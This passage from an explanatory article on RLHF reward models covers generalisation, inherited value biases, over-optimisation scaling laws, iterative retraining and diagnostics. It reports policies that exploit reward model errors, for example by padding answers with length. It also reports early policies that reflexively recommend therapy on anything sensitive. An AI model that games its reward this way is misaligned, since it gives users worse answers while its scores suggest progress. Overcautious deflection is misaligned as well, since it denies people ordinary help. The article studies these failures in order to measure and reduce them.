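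Accuracy also varies by subject, which a single average doesn't show. *DualEval* (2026) tested a public reward model on votes by chatbot users and found that it picked the response the user preferred in 70.8% of mathematics pairs but only 57.3% of coding pairs. With 195 coding pairs, the margin of error is 7 points, so the model may have done little better than guessing on coding.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models prefer responses in the style a prompt requests. Each item has four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a separate prompt requesting each style, so the correct response depends on the prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first in the table of reward models in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), but it picked the response in the requested style in only 68.0% of *RMGAP*'s pairs.

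There is less evidence on how well reward models carry over to new people. InstructGPT's reward models lost under 3 percentage points of accuracy when predicting the preferences of contractors whose data they hadn't trained on, but all the contractors followed the same instructions. When the instructions and the text change along with the people, the losses are harder to predict.

### When earlier training hurts

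Le and colleagues tested transfer between datasets with the same stated goal. For helpfulness they used Anthropic's comparisons, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, and for harmlessness they used Anthropic's comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. Each 8-billion-parameter model learned from the labels of a smaller model trained on the same dataset. They measured how much more accurate the large model was than the small one, on that dataset and on the others.

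The Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 did worse than its small teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons but beat it by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback. Neither result could have been predicted from its 0.3-point gain on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons. With one training method, a Llama model lost almost 16 points on HelpSteer3 but gained 10 on Anthropic's comparisons and 6 on UltraFeedback.

These losses are measured against a smaller model trained on the same source, so they don't show that using the source data was worse than not using it. Direct evidence that pre-training can hurt comes mainly from Askell and colleagues' tests with scrambled symbol rankings and with Reddit votes alone. WorldPM shows only that more votes brought no lasting improvement on subjective preferences.

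Whether similarity between the source and target improves transfer depends on the kind of similarity. Similar preferences helped in the symbol test. Similar subject matter seems less important, since votes from a mathematics forum alone were good preparation for general chat. The HelpSteer3 result shows that sharing a label such as "helpful" does not guarantee transfer. None of these studies measured similarity in advance and then checked whether it predicted the gain on a new target.

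Before fine-tuning, a developer can roughly check whether the pre-trained reward model's preferences match the target preferences by having it score 200 comparisons from the target set. If it picks the labelled winner 65% of the time, the preferences overlap. If it does so only 40% of the time, they conflict, although the network may still have the right features and need only to reverse how it weighs them. The check can miss a conflict that affects a small share of the comparisons, so reading those where the model scores the rejected response much higher can help.

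Mixing preference datasets reduces the risk of choosing a bad one. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public datasets and found that one helped more with safety and staying on topic, while the other helped more with factual accuracy. Combining the two gave a better average score than either alone for every base model they tried.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model also starts with preferences that don't come from the comparison data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for these preferences in 10 leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. They used 54 versions of the question, half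 of which asked about the worst thing instead.

They then used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words by two kinds of value. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included about four communion words and two agency words.

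The difference already existed in the language models. Llama gave agency words a higher probability than Gemma did, both before and after instruction training. Christian and colleagues also computed an implicit reward from the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, the idea behind DPO. To stop very unlikely tokens from dominating, they multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, the resulting score favored Llama more for "Freedom" than for "Love".

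To see how much preference data it takes to change this, the researchers trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings:

| Preference data | What happened to the difference |
|---|---|
| 13,000 to 53,000 comparisons | It remained |
| 77,000 comparisons | It narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing |
| About 100,000 comparisons | Llama and Gemma became similar |
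| About 100,000 comparisons, with Qwen as a third base | Qwen still differed from both |
| More than 630,000 comparisons, in models by another team | A large difference remained |

The other team had used a training method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

Five hundred comparisons would hardly affect such a difference if they changed the model at the same rate as the training data Christian and colleagues used. At their batch size, one pass through 500 comparisons takes about 31 updates, and they saved their first snapshot after 1,000. But their data was general, and few of its comparisons would have involved a choice between freedom and love. Several hundred labels aimed at that choice might change the difference much faster, but these experiments didn't test this. The study also doesn't show which model is closer to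 what people think, and one-word answers may exaggerate differences that matter less in a full response.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models also inherit abilities from their base models. Those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better on mathematics than ones ten times larger built on Llama, whichever preference data they trained on. Fine-tuning on a small target set depends on inheritance, so a developer can't simply get rid of it.

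### Over-optimisation and the number of labels

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more judgements than people can supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label up to 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses were improving.

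They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between a response's new and old probability. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

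Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. For best-of-N, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls, even as the proxy's score keeps rising.

More labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training for four passes instead of one made no difference, while four times as much data helped substantially, so the problem wasn't a lack of updates. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer labels to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicted other results at OpenAI.

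A threshold of 2,000 labels probably isn't universal. Askell and colleagues' larger models learned from 500 comparisons after preference pre-training, and Galatolo and Beloucif's probes learned something from 500 human labels without that pre-training. The threshold seems to depend on which features the network starts with and how training uses them.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach, with *M* training comparisons, closely followed

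$$R_{\text{peak}}=a+b\sqrt{\log M}$$

This curve rises slowly and has no threshold at 2,000. Doubling from 600 comparisons to 1,200 produces about 13% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000, and doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 produces about 10%. The same form fitted nearly as well when random noise had reversed 33.6% of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results about as well, so the square root matters less than the diminishing returns.

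Aouad and colleagues explain the curve with a simple model. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which a share *p* would suit a new prompt, and the labels carry no information about any others. The best a policy can do is choose the best of about 2*pM* candidates. If quality varies normally with standard deviation σ, and the policy's KL divergence may not exceed *K*, the average gain is at most

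$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

So the amount of optimisation worth doing grows with the log of the number of labels. The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows *p*. With 500 labels, the limit on useful divergence is 6.9 if *p* is 1 (equivalent to best-of-N with about 2,700 responses) and 2.4 if *p* is 0.01 (equivalent to best-of-N with 28).

The simple model also leaves out how reward models generalise, reducing it to the single number *p*. None of the test responses appeared in the training comparisons, so the proxies' success depended on applying what they had learned to new text. The experiment is also weak evidence about small datasets. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the most labels had 500 updates, while the one with the fewest had a single update on comparisons from just two prompts. A developer with 500 labels on 500 prompts and a well-tuned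 probe could do much better or worse than the curve suggests.

An AI supplied all the labels in both studies, so the proxies had to imitate another reward model, whose labels had none of the mistakes and disagreements found in human labels. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

### Why a fixed reward model weakens

Part of the loss comes from ordinary selection. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality *X* plus an independent error *Z*, both normally distributed around zero. Responses with a score of *s* then have an average true quality of

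$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the reward model's errors vary as much as the quality of the responses does, a response that scores 2 has a true quality of 1 on average. The score overstates the gain, but choosing a higher-scoring response still helps.

Quality starts to fall when the reward model's errors change as training changes the policy. For example, labellers may correctly prefer longer answers in most cases because they contain more information, so the reward model learns to reward length. A policy trained on that reward model then writes longer and longer answers, until they are longer than any the labellers saw and the extra words only make them worse.

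When Anthropic collected harmlessness data, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model's training data had many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to dangerous questions. Early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had moved to the upper end of the range covered by the labelled responses, while their helpfulness scores were still within the usual range.

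A small target set leaves more room for this, because a penalised probe gives no weight to features on which the labelled pairs don't differ. If every labelled answer were factually accurate, for example, the probe would not reward accuracy, and a policy could become less accurate without lowering its score.

Limiting how far the policy moves reduces the damage but also limits the benefit. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that a larger policy gained less from the same reward model, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance.

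### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Anthropic addressed this by continuing to collect labels. About once a week for five weeks, it trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare that policy's responses, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model. It showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a single policy's responses less varied. The process produced 22,000 new comparisons about helpfulness.

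Anthropic trained two policies with identical settings to check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data. The first policy's reward model was trained on 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original model. The second's was trained on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between responses from the original model, best-of-N sampling and policies trained earlier. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Its data was both more varied and more recent, so the test doesn't separate the effects of variety and recency. It also doesn't show whether 100 new labels a week would be enough, since Anthropic averaged about 4,400 a week.

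Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough prediction for retraining. If a policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gains add up to

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the first few rounds help most. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, which requires enough new labels each time. Retraining also doesn't reduce the errors that α already includes, such as those from ordinary selection.

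Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried to get some of this benefit from old labels. Before each round of reinforcement learning, their method has the policy answer the prompts in an existing preference dataset. It then fine-tunes the reward model on 2,000 comparisons in which a labelled response resembles the policy's answer in style. They used GPT-2 medium, a very small model by current standards, and about 75,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 1,000 pairs of answers for each result.

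The baselines are policies whose reward models were trained on random comparisons. Each cell gives the new method's win rate after one round and after two.

| Which labelled response had to resemble the policy's | Against 2,000 random comparisons | Against 75,000 random comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 54%, 55% | 38%, 41% |
| The winner in half, the loser in the other half | 50%, 53% | 36%, 55% |
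| The loser | 53%, 57% | 37%, 55% |
| The winner | 56%, 59% | 40%, 41% |

After two rounds, every version beat the small baseline, by margins ranging from barely detectable to clear. Two versions also beat the large baseline, including the one that did worst against the small baseline. The version that did best against the small baseline clearly lost to the large one. Variation between training runs could easily explain this inconsistency. The second round also gave the policy more training, which may explain part of the improvement.

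The method reduces computing time but not labelling, because it chooses from 75,000 already labelled comparisons. Only the version that requires both responses to resemble the policy's could choose pairs before anyone labels them, and it performed worse than the large baseline. Someone with 500 labels has too few to filter this way, but could use the same similarity measure to choose public comparisons to add.

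### Does benchmark accuracy predict a better policy?

The most thorough evidence on this comes from Malik and colleagues' *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. The researchers also used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's *RewardBench 2* score predicted its average result on those tests well, with a correlation of 0.87.

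The results were different when 17 of the reward models were used for reinforcement learning. The starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on preferences with DPO averaged 60.3. Among reward models that suited the policy, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version. So above a modest level, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy.

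Reward models did much worse when they started from a different model than the policy did. The Tulu policy and Meta's Llama Instruct both come from the same original Llama model but were trained differently afterward. When the reward model started from Llama Instruct, the Tulu policy often failed to improve, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't fix this. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning.

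Best-of-16 may tolerate reward model errors better because it only chooses among responses that the starting policy would generate anyway. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point and exploit those errors. This would help explain why Frick and colleagues found that the top reward models on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading that reward model. For a small target set, a public reward model with an excellent score may therefore be fine for best-of-N but a poor choice for reinforcement learning.

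Their policy tests mostly have known answers, so they provide little evidence about matters of taste. A reward model adapted to an unusual group's preferences might produce exactly the policy the group wants and still get a mediocre benchmark score.

### Telling the failures apart

A disappointing policy could result from too few labels, labels from the wrong people, values inherited from the base model, or a policy that has moved away from the labelled responses. More labels of the same kind would fix only the first. A developer can separate the causes by testing the reward model on three small sets of new comparisons:

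| Likely cause | Original labellers, starting policy's responses | Intended users, the same responses | Original labellers, trained policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Low accuracy | Low | Low |
| Wrong population | High | Low | High |
| Policy drift | High | High | Low |
| Inherited bias | Often high | Often high | Depends on the base model |

With 100 comparisons in each set, the margin of error is about 9 points, so this test detects only large failures. Having both groups label the same pairs makes the comparison between them more precise and rules out the possibility that one group got harder questions.

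Low accuracy everywhere can also mean that the labels are noisy or that the task is hard. To check for a shortage of labels, a developer can train two reward models on different halves of the target set and compare their choices on unlabelled pairs, which needs no new labels. If the models often disagree, the result depends heavily on which labels are in the set, and more labels should help. If they agree with each other but not with the held-out labels, the problem is more likely to be the features or the labels.

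The same trick helps to find bias inherited from the base model. A developer trains reward models from two different base models on the same 500 labels and has them score the same unlabelled pairs. If these reward models disagree much more often than two that share a base but were trained on different halves of the labels, the choice of base model determines many of the results. People can then label some of the pairs on which the models disagree. The check can't rule out a bias, because reward models from two bases with the same bias will agree.

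Policy drift is the easiest kind of shift to misread, because a reward model's accuracy falls even when it is working properly. As responses improve, the two in each pair become closer in quality and harder to rank. Anthropic's final reward model was trained on data from every stage, yet its accuracy fell from 74% on responses from the original model to 70% on those from best-of-N sampling and 67% on those from trained policies.

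A better test is to compare the win rate predicted from the scores with the win rate when people compare the responses. If a trained policy's responses score 1.5 points higher than the starting policy's on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer them 82% of the time. If people prefer them in only 120 of 200 comparisons, or 60%, the 22-point gap is far larger than the 7-point margin of error, and the scores overstate the improvement. Repeating the test during training shows when the two rates start to differ, and the developer can go back to the last policy before that point while people label new responses.
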